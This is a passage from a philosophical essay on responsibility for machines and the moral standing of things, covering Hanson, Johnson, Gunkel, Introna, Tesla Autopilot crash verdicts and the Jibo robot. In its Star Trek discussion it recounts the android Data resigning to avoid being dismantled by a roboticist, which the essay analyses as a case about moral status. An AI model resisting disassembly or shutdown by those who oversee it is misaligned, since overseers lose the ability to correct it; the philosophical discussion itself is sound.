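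He does not think the car is responsible by itself. He accepts that responsibility requires awareness and free choice, and that only the humans have these. But he argues that awareness and free choice are not enough, because nobody can be responsible for running a man down unless it has happened, and it could not have happened without the car.

An obvious objection is that we don't punish cars. Hanson answers that courts decide guilt before punishment, so being punished can't be what makes someone responsible. He also suggests that some punishments target the combination of person and machine, such as suspending a reckless driver's licence, which separates the driver from the car.

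Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Hanson is right about the order in which courts decide, but his main argument fails. A deed has to happen before anyone can be responsible for it, but it doesn't follow that everything the deed required shares in the responsibility. A debt, for example, requires a lender, but the lender doesn't owe part of it. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied to Hanson that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

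In the murder example, even the victim was necessary, since the plan depended on his giving chase. Hanson leaves out factors that are trivial or constant, such as the make of the car or the presence of oxygen, but the victim is neither. Presumably Hanson would say that the victim suffered the deed and did not do it. Hanson then needs a criterion other than necessity to tell the doer from everything else the deed required.

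Hanson also argues that his view explains why people have more responsibility when they use more powerful equipment. In his example, a father warns his daughter to be careful on her bicycle and later in a car, and she eventually becomes President and can order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility is far greater each time although she is the same person, and Hanson thinks an individualist can't account for this. But what people owe depends on their situation as well as on who they are. A nurse should take more care when carrying a baby than a pillow, and we can explain this without supposing that the nurse has become part of a different agent.

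Hanson's best case is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients in several European countries for donated organs. It takes account of compatibility, age, waiting time, distance and the balance between countries. People can presumably override it, but ordinarily no person picks the patient who gets a particular kidney. Hanson uses this against Illies and Meijers, who always assign the ordinary responsibility for an action to a person. He asks which person has that responsibility in this case.

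One answer is that the people who chose the criteria and continue to apply them are responsible. A school that fills its places by lottery doesn't choose any particular child, but it is still responsible for using a lottery.

Levy (2018) argues in *Socializing Responsibility* that several people, or institutions, can together make up an agent that is responsible for what it does, which supports part of Hanson's view. This is more plausible than including the car in such an agent, because an institution can hear a complaint, give reasons and change its rules.

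### Johnson's triad

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), gives machines a place in moral action without making them responsible. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving a hand.
3. The mental states cause this behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
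5. The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first, if the third is allowed to cover internal states that aren't mental. A computer's internal states can, for instance, cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But she argues that a computer has no mental states and, above all, no intention to act, which in her view comes from freedom. She concludes that computer systems "are not and can never be (autonomous, independent) moral agents".

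Johnson's argument doesn't support the word "never." Some programs behave unpredictably, and she says we have no way of knowing whether this is like human freedom in the way that matters. This uncertainty is a reason not to call them moral agents, but it doesn't show that no computer could ever be one.

Johnson also denies that computers are morally neutral. She finds three kinds of intentionality at work when someone uses a computer system: the designer's, the system's and the user's. The system's intentionality lies in how it is set up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She compares the system to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, so it would be a mistake to treat the explosion as a natural event like a rockfall.

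The word "intentionality" is open to the same objections here as when Verbeek applies it to technologies, but Johnson's point does not depend on the word. The point requires only that somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure and somebody else buried it.

Johnson's next example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns the most efficient way of doing so. After a while its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. Johnson thinks they are just as responsible for it, because people who release something they don't fully understand are taking a risk. This is a good answer to Matthias, who concludes too quickly that if designers could not predict what a machine would do, we can't fairly hold them responsible.

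### A crash in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

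The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the death of a passerby in a crash involving a Model S's automated driving. Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

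An instrumentalist can explain the verdict easily. McGee stopped watching the road, and Tesla designed and sold the system he was relying on. The car was McGee's tool and Tesla's product, so the jury only had to divide the responsibility between them.

Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here, because McGee could have left the phone where it was and the jury did not have to suppose that the car had learned on its own to ignore stop signs. A driverless car that had learned dangerous behavior from other traffic despite careful testing would come closer, although a company would still have decided to put it on the road.

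On Hanson's view, McGee, the car and its software acted together. He counts the designers of Eurotransplant as part of the system they designed, so he would probably include Tesla's engineers too. This view is partly right, since reaching for a phone wouldn't have killed anybody if McGee hadn't been in the car. But the jury had to decide how much of the responsibility was Tesla's, and saying that the whole combination was responsible doesn't help with that.

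Johnson would examine the designers, the system and the user. McGee meant only to pick up his phone, but he took a serious risk by looking away. The designers had built a system that would keep driving while he did so, and we can ask whether they should have expected this and guarded against it. We can also question the system's name. IT之家 reports that in a separate case about a fatal crash in California in 2023, the judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. Johnson would include the system in her explanation of the crash, but she would not assign it any of the blame.

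In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The finding makes the driver's conduct more important than it would be if Autopilot had been controlling the speed, but it doesn't settle whether the driver was to blame, since people sometimes press the wrong pedal. Hanson could say that Autopilot, once overridden, was no longer part of the doer. He would then be relying on the question of who had control, which is the question the individualist wanted to ask.

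### Gunkel's objection

In 2017 Gunkel discussed Hanson, Verbeek and Johnson as defenders of a hybrid view of responsibility. He also quotes Johnson as an instrumentalist, which shows how close the two positions can be. He grants that the hybrid view suits a world in which people rarely act alone. But someone still has to decide which parts of the network answer for what happened and which were mere instruments, and people can make that decision in ways that protect themselves.

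Gunkel gives three examples. At the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, functionaries said that they had only followed orders, which pushed responsibility up the chain of command. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, senior American officials pushed it down by blaming "a few bad apples". In the 2008 financial crisis, banks had bundled and resold mortgages in such complicated ways that, according to Gunkel, nobody could be identified as responsible for the collapse.

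None of these examples is mainly about machines, and nobody in them needed Hanson's theory to shift the blame. The excuse didn't always work. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, following orders was already no defence, although it could count towards a lighter sentence. The examples show that people in large organisations try to pass on blame, which is a problem for every theory of responsibility. An instrumentalist who holds that only humans can be responsible for what a Tesla does still has to choose between the driver, the engineers and the executives who approved the name.

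The objection is more serious when the machine itself is supposed to take some of the responsibility. Suppose the Miami jury could have assigned 20% of the responsibility to the software itself. Software has no money. If its share reduced what the people had to pay, the victims would lose a fifth of their compensation. If somebody else had to pay the software's share, it would have been simpler to assign that share to them in the first place.

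Hanson can avoid this difficulty because he doesn't give the machine its own share of responsibility. But under his theory, a company could still say that "the system" was responsible and say no more. He could add a rule that the humans in a combination must together answer for the whole harm, whatever the machine's part in it. That would protect victims, but including the machine would then make no difference to who had to answer.

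### Causation, blame and liability

The best reply to Gunkel is that "responsible" has several meanings, and sharing responsibility in one sense does not mean sharing it in the others. A faulty brake can be responsible for a crash in the sense of causing it, but blame requires more than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* includes among the usual conditions that the person had a causal connection to the outcome and could consider the possible consequences. Liability is a duty to pay for harm, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong. Johnson adds accountability, the obligation to explain oneself to people entitled to an explanation.

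So we can say that Autopilot contributed to the crash in Florida without blaming it or asking it to pay. This keeps what is right in Hanson's view, that people often need things to do what they do.

The distinction also helps with Matthias's gap. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm even if it could not have prevented it. Johnson cites Matteo Santoro and colleagues, who use this to argue that we sometimes hold people responsible for things they could not control. Michael Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for what one builds is part of being an engineer. Both replies can help settle who pays or who owes an explanation, though neither shows that a careful engineer deserves blame.

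Johnson replies that people confuse the decision to use machines that nobody can understand or control with the decision to accept that nobody will answer for them. A society could use such machines and still require someone to answer for them, so whether a responsibility gap appears "depends on human choices not technological complexity". This argument is convincing for liability and accountability, which people can assign by making rules, but less convincing for blame, because a law can't make an innocent person guilty.

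Gunkel's worry about shifting responsibility applies to these rules too. In 2026 a Florida senator, Tom Leek, proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It stalled in committee in March, but 快科技 notes that Leek could bring it back. Liability also does not always bring accountability. Tesla settled the California case before it reached a jury, on terms that IT之家 describes as confidential. Such a settlement may compensate the victims, but the company does not have to explain itself to a jury in public.

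Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue against both dismissing the responsibility gap and relying on a quick technical or legal fix. They want designers to aim for meaningful human control, which includes thinking about the people and organisations around a machine as well as the machine. Such control addresses blame better than strict liability can, because someone who understands a system and can stop it may deserve blame for not doing so. But the control has to be real, and Matthias points out that a person can't supervise a machine that works too fast or has much better information.

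The same questions arise for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone without step-by-step instructions. Suppose that a small company lets an agent pay its bills, and the agent pays a forged invoice. On Johnson's approach, we would ask what risks the developer and the company took. The developer may have known that forged invoices often fooled the agent and kept quiet about it. The company may have set no limit on payments. Johnson mentions work by Peter Asaro on applying existing law to such agents, including product liability and the rules that make one party answer for another, as employers do for employees. (Making the agent itself a legal person would not help the company unless somebody gave the agent money to pay with.)

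The company could also require a manager to approve each payment, so that someone can always be held accountable. If the manager has time to read the invoices but approves them unread, blaming the manager is fair. But if four hundred invoices arrive every morning and the manager has five seconds to decide on each, blaming the manager is as unfair as blaming the technician on Earth for losing the rover in a sandstorm.

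## Letting things be: Heidegger, Levinas and Introna

The jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, and it had no reason to ask whether anyone owed the Tesla anything. Lucas Introna, who studies technology and organisations at Lancaster University, thinks we should ask this about cars, bolts and plastic cups. He draws on Martin Heidegger and Emmanuel Levinas, although neither held this view. Heidegger wrote at length about things but hardly treated them as a matter of ethics. Levinas, who wrote mostly about ethics, was concerned with other people.

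### The jug

In *The Thing* (2001), the English text of a lecture he first gave in 1949, Heidegger asks what makes a jug a jug. A scientist who weighs it and a shopkeeper who prices it both describe an object, something that stands opposite a person who observes or uses it. Heidegger thinks this leaves out what matters. The jug remains a vessel, he says, whether or not anyone has it in mind. A potter made it, but that isn't what makes it a vessel. The potter had to make it because it was to hold and pour.

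Pouring connects the jug to the spring that the water comes from, which runs through rock and fills with rain. It also connects the jug to the people who drink the water, and to the god that worshippers may offer wine to. In *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, Heidegger concludes that earth, sky, mortals and divinities are all present in the pouring, and he calls them the fourfold. *Poetry, Language, Thought* explains that people are mortals because only they are "capable of death as death", and that the divinities are messengers of the godhead. *On the Ethics of (Object) Things* (Introna, 2003) gives a version that doesn't depend on believing in gods, in which the four are usefulness, possibility, finitude and transcendence.

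In *The Thing*, Heidegger calls the interplay of the four "the world" and writes, "The thing things world." Introna explains the idea of a world with a pen. A pen is a pen, and not just a plastic tube of ink, because there are also paper, desks, messages to write down and people to read them. In his early work, Heidegger described this web of relations as it appears to people with purposes. Later he tried to describe it without putting those people at the centre. A thing "things world" by bringing such a web together. Someone who looks properly at a worn chair by a window, or a labourer's dirty shoes by a door, may notice a whole way of life that a list of uses would leave out.

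Heidegger also makes a pun on the German word *bedingt*, which means "conditioned" but contains *Ding*, the word for thing. He calls people "the conditioned ones" because we depend on things as well as make them. His account describes what people can learn by paying attention to a jug, but it does not yet give a reason to think that we could wrong the jug by dropping it.

### Stock on standby

Heidegger thought that modern people find this kind of attention difficult. In *The Question Concerning Technology* he warns that regarding technology as neutral makes us "utterly blind" to its essence. He takes that essence to be a way of seeing the world, not a collection of machines, and calls it enframing (*Gestell*). Enframing makes everything look like standing reserve, stock kept ready until someone needs it.

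The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* describes Heidegger's contrast between an old wooden bridge, which lets the river run its course, and a hydroelectric plant, which turns the river into a store of power. Plunkett (2021), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, quotes his complaint that nature has become "a gigantic gasoline station". Heidegger worried less about people using rivers than about their becoming unable to see a river as anything but a resource.

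The alternative is letting be (*Gelassenheit*, often translated as "releasement"). Introna, following the scholar Krzysztof Ziarek, places it somewhere between acting and doing nothing. It differs from leaving things alone, because people had to build the bridge. A gardener is in roughly this position, because she can't make her tomatoes grow, but they would do badly without her. *Letting things Be for themselves* (2018) describes letting be as a form of life in which people stay intellectually independent of technology.

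Andrew Feenberg doubts that modern life is as bleak as Heidegger thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that people often have close relationships with particular artefacts, and that we can't dismiss these as further cases of enframing. Jibo's owners are a good example. If Feenberg is right, many people already know how to see a thing as more than stock.

Plunkett raises a different difficulty. Heidegger says that modern technology keeps people from being what they essentially are, and keeps rivers and animals from being what they are. On Plunkett's reading, the claim about people is more basic and explains the other. (Plunkett is far from certain of this, since Heidegger's later writing is metaphorical and unsystematic.) If so, we should let a river be because doing so is part of living as human beings should. That may be a good reason to treat rivers well,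 but it sounds more like an ideal of character than a duty to the river.

### From the face to the kitchen spoon

For Levinas, ethics begins when one person faces another. Someone who meets a stranger's eyes is already responsible for the stranger, without having promised anything or knowing what sort of person the stranger is. Levinas puts the face's unspoken appeal into words as "Thou shalt not kill". A person is always more than any category they fit into, and Levinas calls this the otherness of the Other. The responsibility for the stranger has no limit, and nobody else can take it over.

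Levinas and Heidegger disagree about where responsibility comes from. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Between Levinas and Heidegger*, Heidegger spreads it among beings, while Levinas gives the other person a privileged role. Benso, in *The Face of Things*, argues that Levinas's ethics leaves out things and that Heidegger's account of things lacks an ethics, and she tries to join the two.

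Silvia Benso makes the case for an ethics of things in everyday terms in Stauffer's *An Interview with Silvia Benso*. People readily accept duties to one another and to dogs and cats, but they are less sure about shrimp. Benso thinks this is because shrimp are less like us. An ethics that protects only what resembles us seems to her a form of narcissism. Since nothing is more other to us than a thing such as a spoon, an ethics that protects what is other should include things.

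Benso then describes a kitchen spoon. Its wood could have stayed a tree, somebody shaped it, and somebody will use it to stir sauces that nobody has planned yet. We can't see any of this in the spoon, but she follows Heidegger in thinking that the spoon brings it together. The spoon's ethical demand is an appeal to be allowed "to be" in its own way, and not to be treated merely as an instance of its kind. She accepts that this appeal has no force behind it and that anyone can ignore it.

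For Benso, ignoring an appeal is a deeper failure than refusing it. She gives the example of a hungry man who asks for bread. Someone who refuses him has at least recognised that he asked, but someone who has already decided that hungry people are lazy doesn't hear him at all. Shoppers who buy Christmas presents that will soon be in a box in the attic seem to fail in a similar way, since they never gave the things enough attention to decide against them. Benso considers the ethics of things "neither higher nor lower" than the ethics of persons, though she doesn't want us to treat spoons as people. She thinks it has no set rules, so we have to work out the right response for ourselves.

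Benso is right that resemblance is a poor basis for ethics, but it doesn't follow that otherness is a better one. Someone who thinks that suffering matters can object to boiling an octopus alive, however little it resembles us, because boiling may hurt it. The same person can exclude a spoon from moral concern without narcissism, because nothing hurts it. Otherness also covers too much, since a shadow and the number seven are at least as different from us as a spoon is. The spoon's history gives Benso a better argument, but the tree, the carver and the cook might give us reasons to look after the spoon even if it had no claim of its own.

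### Introna's argument

Introna starts from a view he half accepts, that makers build values and interests into artefacts, which then push their users towards some actions and away from others. He calls the ethics that goes with it the "ethics of monsters", after the sociologist John Law's word for mixtures of people and machines. It can support useful demands, such as warnings on tobacco or labels on fairly traded food, and Introna is disappointed that actor-network theorists so rarely make any. But it still considers things only because of what they might do to people. His argument that such an ethics defeats itself has four steps:

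1. A human-centred ethics values things only for what they do for people or to them, so people may dump anything that is no longer useful.
2. People and things belong to the same networks and make each other what they are, so nobody can draw a firm boundary between them.
3. A network that treats some of its members as disposable comes to treat all of them as available for its purposes.
4. People therefore become disposable too.

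Introna uses a forgotten PIN as evidence that this has already happened. The bank machine will not pay out until the customer enters the right number, and until then the customer has no significance for it. Getting a new PIN requires a passport or driving licence, so people need the right objects to prove who they are.

Introna thinks we should never have assumed that moral consideration had limits, so he doesn't propose adding things to the list of protected beings, as people have added animals. He wants a practice, which he calls mindfulness, of noticing what our dealings with things reveal. Someone about to throw away a polystyrene cup could ask what sort of world has such cups in it, and what throwing it away shows about them. A landfill can remind us that our projects run down and end, as we do. Introna also observes that nobody decorates a disposable cup, and he connects decoration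 with honour through its Latin root. By 2009 he preferred to call "letting be" an ethos, because he had come to think that ethics rested on a will to power.

His example of a better relationship is the one between artisans and their tools. Artisans know each tool, maintain it with care and may be distressed to lose it, even though a shop could supply another. The example is good, but it also shows how close letting be can come to ordinary use. A woodworker sharpens a chisel by grinding steel off it, and values it largely because it cuts well. If this is letting be, the woodworker may act exactly as a careful instrumentalist would and differ only in attitude.

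Introna asks designers to trace as many of a product's connections as they can, to consider which relationships it will make possible and what it will hide, and to design things "not just as means but also as ends in themselves". He takes the idea that products hide things from the American philosopher Albert Borgmann, who calls a product a device if it supplies something while concealing the work behind it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a thermostat supplies warmth without the chopping and tending that a wood fire needs. The entry acknowledges that devices are sometimes necessary.

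Borgmann also thinks that good attitudes need suitable surroundings. In a passage that opens Tonkinwise's *ethics by design, or the ethos of things*, he says that calls for courage and care will achieve little in a material culture designed for comfort, just as nobody gets good at reading animal tracks in a city. If he is right, designers may do more than philosophers to encourage mindfulness.

It is harder to say what designing a thing as an end in itself would involve. Verbeek (2005) discusses Eternally Yours, a Dutch design initiative, which held that making products cleaner is not enough if people keep throwing them away while they still work. Eternally Yours, and presumably Introna, would approve of a kettle that its owners want to keep for thirty years. But Eternally Yours wants products to be kept longer to reduce pressure on the environment, and anyone can accept that reason without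 believing that a kettle is an end in itself.

### The trial of Data

In *The 'measure of a man' and the ethics of machines*, Introna (2003) applies the argument to an episode of *Star Trek*. Data is an android and a decorated officer on a starship. Commander Maddox, a roboticist, wants to take Data apart to build more androids like him, but can't guarantee that he will survive. Data resigns to avoid this. Maddox replies that a machine is property and can't resign, any more than the ship's computer can refuse a refit. Captain Louvois, a military lawyer, rules in Maddox's favor, and Data's captain, Picard, challenges the ruling.

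At the hearing, Data's friend Riker has to argue against him, or the ruling will stand. Riker removes Data's hand, points out that a man built it, and switches Data off. Picard replies that people are machines too, and that parents don't own the children they make. Maddox defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and Picard gets him to concede that Data seems to have the first two. Picard then asks what Maddox would do with thousands of Datas. Maddox says he would send them on dangerous missions, and accepts that to some extent they would be expendable. "If they're expendable, disposable, aren't we?" Picard asks. Louvois decides that Data is certainly a machine but is not Starfleet's property.

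Introna is less satisfied with the ruling than most viewers will be, because Picard won by showing that Data was enough like a human being. Humans chose that test, and nobody questioned their right to choose it. Introna imagines a society in which an android majority made having a reusable body the test of ethical significance, and humans would fail it. He thinks the court should have asked what people valued about Data as Data.

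He proposes that decisions like this should respect four difficulties, which he calls aporias:

- **The suspension of the law.** Judges should set aside their usual categories and look at the case afresh, an idea Introna takes from Jacques Derrida.
- **Letting the Other speak.** They should look for whatever unsettles their categories. Introna thinks that machines can do this too, for example by breaking down.
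- **Undecidability.** They have to decide before they can settle every doubt, and they should say openly that they may be wrong.
- **Justice.** They should remember all the others who also had a claim on their attention and resources.

By 2010 Introna was describing this attitude as hospitality, in which people and machines live together in a community of those who have nothing in common.

It is odd that Introna gives Data's words as an example of the Other speaking. Data tells Maddox that if the experiments destroy him, "something unique and wonderful will be lost", but Introna had earlier included uniqueness among the standards that people choose because they happen to meet them. Data's speech also persuades us partly because he understands what may happen to him and objects to it, whereas a chair breaking down doesn't tell us that the chair minds.

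### Does disposability spread?

A nurse wears a new pair of gloves for each patient and then throws them away. The gloves, the nurse and the patient all belong to the same network, and nursing would hardly be possible without the equipment. But the hospital treats gloves as disposable because it doesn't treat patients that way. So treating one part of a network as disposable doesn't automatically make the other parts disposable. This is true even if nobody can draw a firm boundary between people and things, just as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can say exactly when dusk begins.

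The forgotten PIN is weak evidence too. Without the PIN, the bank machine can't distinguish the customer from a thief, so withholding the cash protects the customer's money. Introna gives a better example of banks neglecting people when he says that cash machines may have led them to close branches, which excludes disabled customers who can't use the machines. But the people who designed that system gave too little thought to human beings, and we can criticise them for that within a human-centred ethics.

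Introna could argue instead that people who get used to throwing things away become readier to discard one another. This may be true, but he offers no evidence for it, and history suggests that people can have one habit without the other. Heidegger found an older attitude of letting be in ancient Greece, where Aristotle described a slave as a living tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Heidegger as saying that everybody in ancient Greece cared for the world, so slavery doesn't refute him. But it does show that a society can treat people as equipment without first getting used to disposable things.

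Picard's question is more persuasive, but only because it is about Data. If Starfleet may use up a being who is intelligent, knows what he is and keeps his promises, it is hard to see what protects Maddox. Nobody would feel threatened if Picard asked whether throwing away a chair made people disposable too. The argument relies on Data's similarity to people, which is the kind of comparison that Introna rejects.

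Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that we owe anything to things. Its reason for not treating things as disposable is that people will otherwise suffer, so the duty it supports is indirect. Introna half acknowledges this when he calls his reasons for thinking that human-centred ethics fails "anthropocentric". Those reasons are a fair criticism of such an ethics on its own terms, but someone could accept them all, treat every cup with respect for the sake of other people, and remain an instrumentalist.

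### Refusing to rank

Introna says that all things deserve moral consideration. He denies that a person and a chair have equal moral significance, but he also rejects every attempt to rank them. This position is coherent, though it sounds contradictory, because he treats the two as incomparable. Even calling them unequal would measure them on a common scale. Similarly, it would be strange to say that a friendship is exactly as good as a poem, and nearly as strange to insist that one of them must be better.

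However, he also says that all things are "equally worthy of moral consideration from the start", and calling them equally worthy compares them. The most charitable reading is that every thing's claims should be considered, but not necessarily upheld. The difficulty is then in deciding which claims to uphold.

Suppose a house is on fire and a rescuer has time to carry out either a sleeping child or a chair. This choice is easy, although Introna thinks that everyday moral choices are difficult, "even always impossible". She may be sorry about the chair, especially if her grandfather made it, and Introna could say that she is recognising a real loss. But we still need to explain why she was right not to hesitate, and the obvious explanation is that the child matters more.

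Letting be is no easier to apply when the choice isn't between a person and a thing. To let an old chair be, its owner presumably has to treat it for woodworm, which means not letting the woodworm be. Nobody who finds a landmine beside a school should let it be, although a landmine is a thing and brings together earth, sky and mortals as a jug does. Introna could reply that letting be is not the same as leaving alone, and that the children have claims too. But that reply requires ranking the children's claims above whatever claim the mine has.

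Introna accepts that people have to choose, and says ethics must "compare the incomparable", a phrase he takes from Levinas. For Levinas, this is necessary because there is never only one other person. Someone who owes everything to each of two people can't give everything to both, so they have to compare, and justice begins with that comparison. Introna extends the problem to every object. He says we should still calculate, but with "fear and trembling", case by case, and without the excuse that "it was just a thing after all".

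This gives some guidance about how to decide. A tribunal that followed the four aporias would ask Data what he wanted, give its reasons, admit its doubts and leave room to reopen the case, and many real tribunals would be better if they did the same. But this doesn't settle what the tribunal should decide, and Introna writes that we can't speculate about how Data's case would have turned out under his approach. Data's survival depended on the outcome, so this is a serious gap. Levinas can at least start from "Thou shalt not kill", but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a stapler.

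Introna's approach also places an enormous burden on people. In *Touching tactfully* (2021), he describes stepping on a bolt in the road, taking it home and keeping it beside his keyboard, where it seemed to question him about how people treat discarded things. He also keeps old glasses and broken watches in a drawer, and wonders whether he is just a hoarder. He accepts that nobody could bear to live with everything in this way, and says that this is the point. An ideal that nobody can reach may still improve people who try. But his approach doesn't help someone decide which object to keep when the drawer has room for only one more.

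### Jibo in the drawer

Jibo's owners behaved much as Introna would hope. In *Touching tactfully*, he borrows the philosopher Alphonso Lingis's thought that what visitors say at a deathbed hardly matters, but they can reach out a hand. Introna extends this to everything that wears out, including rusting bolts. The WIRED reviewer who felt that he owed Jibo "a little hospice" responded similarly, as did the girl in Tennessee who asked about burying the robot. For Introna, these responses could be a way of paying attention to something that will end, though an instrumentalist would call them a mistake.

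Introna would be less happy that Jibo moved people because it acted like a companion, since he says explicitly that we should not make things like us. Letting Jibo be would mean caring for it as the plastic machine it was, without pretending it was a small person. Unlike a relational approach, this would give the same consideration to the Vector and the Aibo that Kenneth Williams never opened, and to his toaster.

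Introna's view also changes how NTT Disruption's plan for a "digital twin" looks. Someone who values the relationship with the robot might be glad to continue it on a phone. But Introna thinks we care for a thing properly when we treat it as singular, and a copy of the persona would suggest that the robot on the shelf was replaceable.

His clearest advice would be for the designers. Jibo was a device in Borgmann's sense because it hid the servers it depended on, and many owners probably gave them little thought until the company closed. Jibo would have been less disposable from the start if it could have kept greeting people and telling jokes without a server. This is good advice, but a consumer organisation could give it too.

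It is much less clear what SQN should have done once it owned the servers. Unlike a jug or a hammer, Jibo depended on servers that somebody had to pay for and power, perhaps with electricity from a hydroelectric plant of the kind Heidegger complained about. Letting the robots go on being what they were might therefore have meant treating a river as a mere source of power. Introna would tell the company to decide with fear and trembling, but he gives it no reason to choose the robots over the river.

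## Whether lifeless things can matter for their own sake

Introna's claim that all things deserve moral consideration depends on Heidegger and Levinas, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects them. Other philosophers have asked in plainer terms whether a stone or a teapot could matter for its own sake. Much of the discussion comes from environmental ethics, where people had already agreed that moral consideration extends beyond humans and had to decide how far.

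### Hunt and Goodpaster

In 1978 the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that a thing needs neither reason nor the capacity to suffer in order to deserve moral consideration, and that being alive is enough. An oak feels nothing, but a drought is still bad for it. W. Murray Hunt asked why Goodpaster had stopped at living things. His challenge comes to something like this:

1. Anyone who denies moral consideration to a class of things needs a reason that isn't arbitrary.
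2. Goodpaster thinks it arbitrary to stop at beings that can suffer, because this leaves out other living things.
3. Stopping at living things leaves out everything that merely exists, and is no less arbitrary.
4. So if oaks deserve moral consideration, stones and teapots do too.

Goodpaster replied in *On stopping at everything* (1980). His argument relies on the idea of interests, which a thing has if events can be good or bad for it:

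1. Morality is essentially connected with doing good and avoiding harm.
2. Nobody can benefit or harm something that has no interests.
3. It makes sense to say that a living thing has interests, but not that an inanimate object does.
4. So living things deserve moral consideration and inanimate objects don't.

If the premises are true, this answers Hunt, because it gives a reason for drawing the line at living things. James (2015), in *Why Old Things Matter*, supports the third premise with the example of a mountain. Erosion may be bad for climbers or hill farmers, but it can't be bad for the mountain, because a mountain can't flourish. Christopher Belshaw has suggested that destroying anything is bad for it, but James points out that even if Belshaw is right, it doesn't follow that we have to refrain from destroying things. Belshaw agrees.

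The third premise is harder to defend for machines than for mountains. An oak has an interest in water although it wants nothing, presumably because its parts work together to keep it going. But a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and it is not obvious why it has no interest in electricity. One answer is that plants grow and repair themselves, which no vacuum cleaner does. This is better than answering that the vacuum cleaner's goals are really its makers' goals, because farmers have bred wheat for their own purposes over thousands of years, and drought is still bad for wheat. Requiring growth and self-repair excludes today's household machines, but engineers might one day build a machine that does both. Someone who finds it absurd that such a machine would have interests can go back to requiring the capacity to suffer, but that excludes the oak too.

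### Valuing a thing and owing it something

Even if Goodpaster is right that we owe nothing to a teapot, it may still be worth caring about apart from its usefulness. Philosophers often treat these ideas as one by saying that anything we have obligations to has "intrinsic value". Himma's *There's something about Mary* (2004) separates two meanings of the phrase. In one sense, a thing has intrinsic value if people typically want it as an end, as John Stuart Mill thought they want happiness. In the other, it has intrinsic value if it is entitled to moral respect. Pleasure has intrinsic value only in the first sense, since people pursue it for its own sake but can have obligations only to the person who feels it.

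We also need to distinguish why something is valuable from how we should value it. A thing has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. It has value for its own sake if we have reason to care about it apart from its usefulness. Strictly speaking, this value is intrinsic only if it comes from what the thing is like in itself. Maarten Franssen, a philosopher at Delft, gives an example in his chapter of Kroes and Verbeek. Suppose a medal saved his great-grandfather's life in the trenches by deflecting a bullet. Franssen could cherish that medal for its own sake, but its value would depend on its history, so an identical medal from a shop wouldn't have it.

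Franssen doesn't expect anyone else to cherish the medal. If a visitor damaged it, he would blame the visitor for interfering with his cherishing it. The visitor's duty to be careful is therefore indirect.

He is mainly interested in kinds of artefact, and he explains their value through the reasons they give people. A good knife has properties, such as sharpness, that give someone who needs to cut something a reason to use it. It is good only as a knife, and may be hopeless as a saw. Some artefacts also seem morally bad. In Franz Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", a machine inscribes an account of the prisoner's offence into his skin, and its efficiency at doing so makes it worse.

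The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that an artefact is bad if it has harmful side-effects, but the harm that Kafka's machine does is its purpose. Franssen also rejects the idea that an artefact is bad if people mostly use it for bad ends. Police officers' guns would not be bad just because criminals did most of the shooting in a town. He concludes that a bad artefact is one that nobody should design, because what it is meant to do is bad. Neutral wording in the specification doesn't excuse the designer. An engineer who receives an order for a landmine that jumps a metre into the air before exploding has to find out why the customer wants it to jump. Asking about the purpose can also show that a suspicious design is acceptable, since a blade that has to cut human skin with little pressure may be a scalpel.

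Franssen therefore shows that an artefact can have non-instrumental moral value, or at least non-instrumental moral badness. But nobody owes Kafka's machine anything. Its designer wronged the prisoners, and destroying the machine would be a kindness to them.

Hoły-Łuczaj and Blok (2022), in *Towards the Phenomenology of Hybrids as Regenerative Design and Use*, explain why environmental philosophers have usually kept intrinsic value for natural things. The tradition goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a natural thing has the source of its movement in itself, while an artefact depends on whoever made it. On this view a tree functions for its own sake and a chair functions for people. Making chairs also uses up trees, so artefacts seem both inferior to nature and a threat to it. (These philosophers set aside nests and beavers' dams, which are also built for a purpose, because human beings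 didn't build them.)

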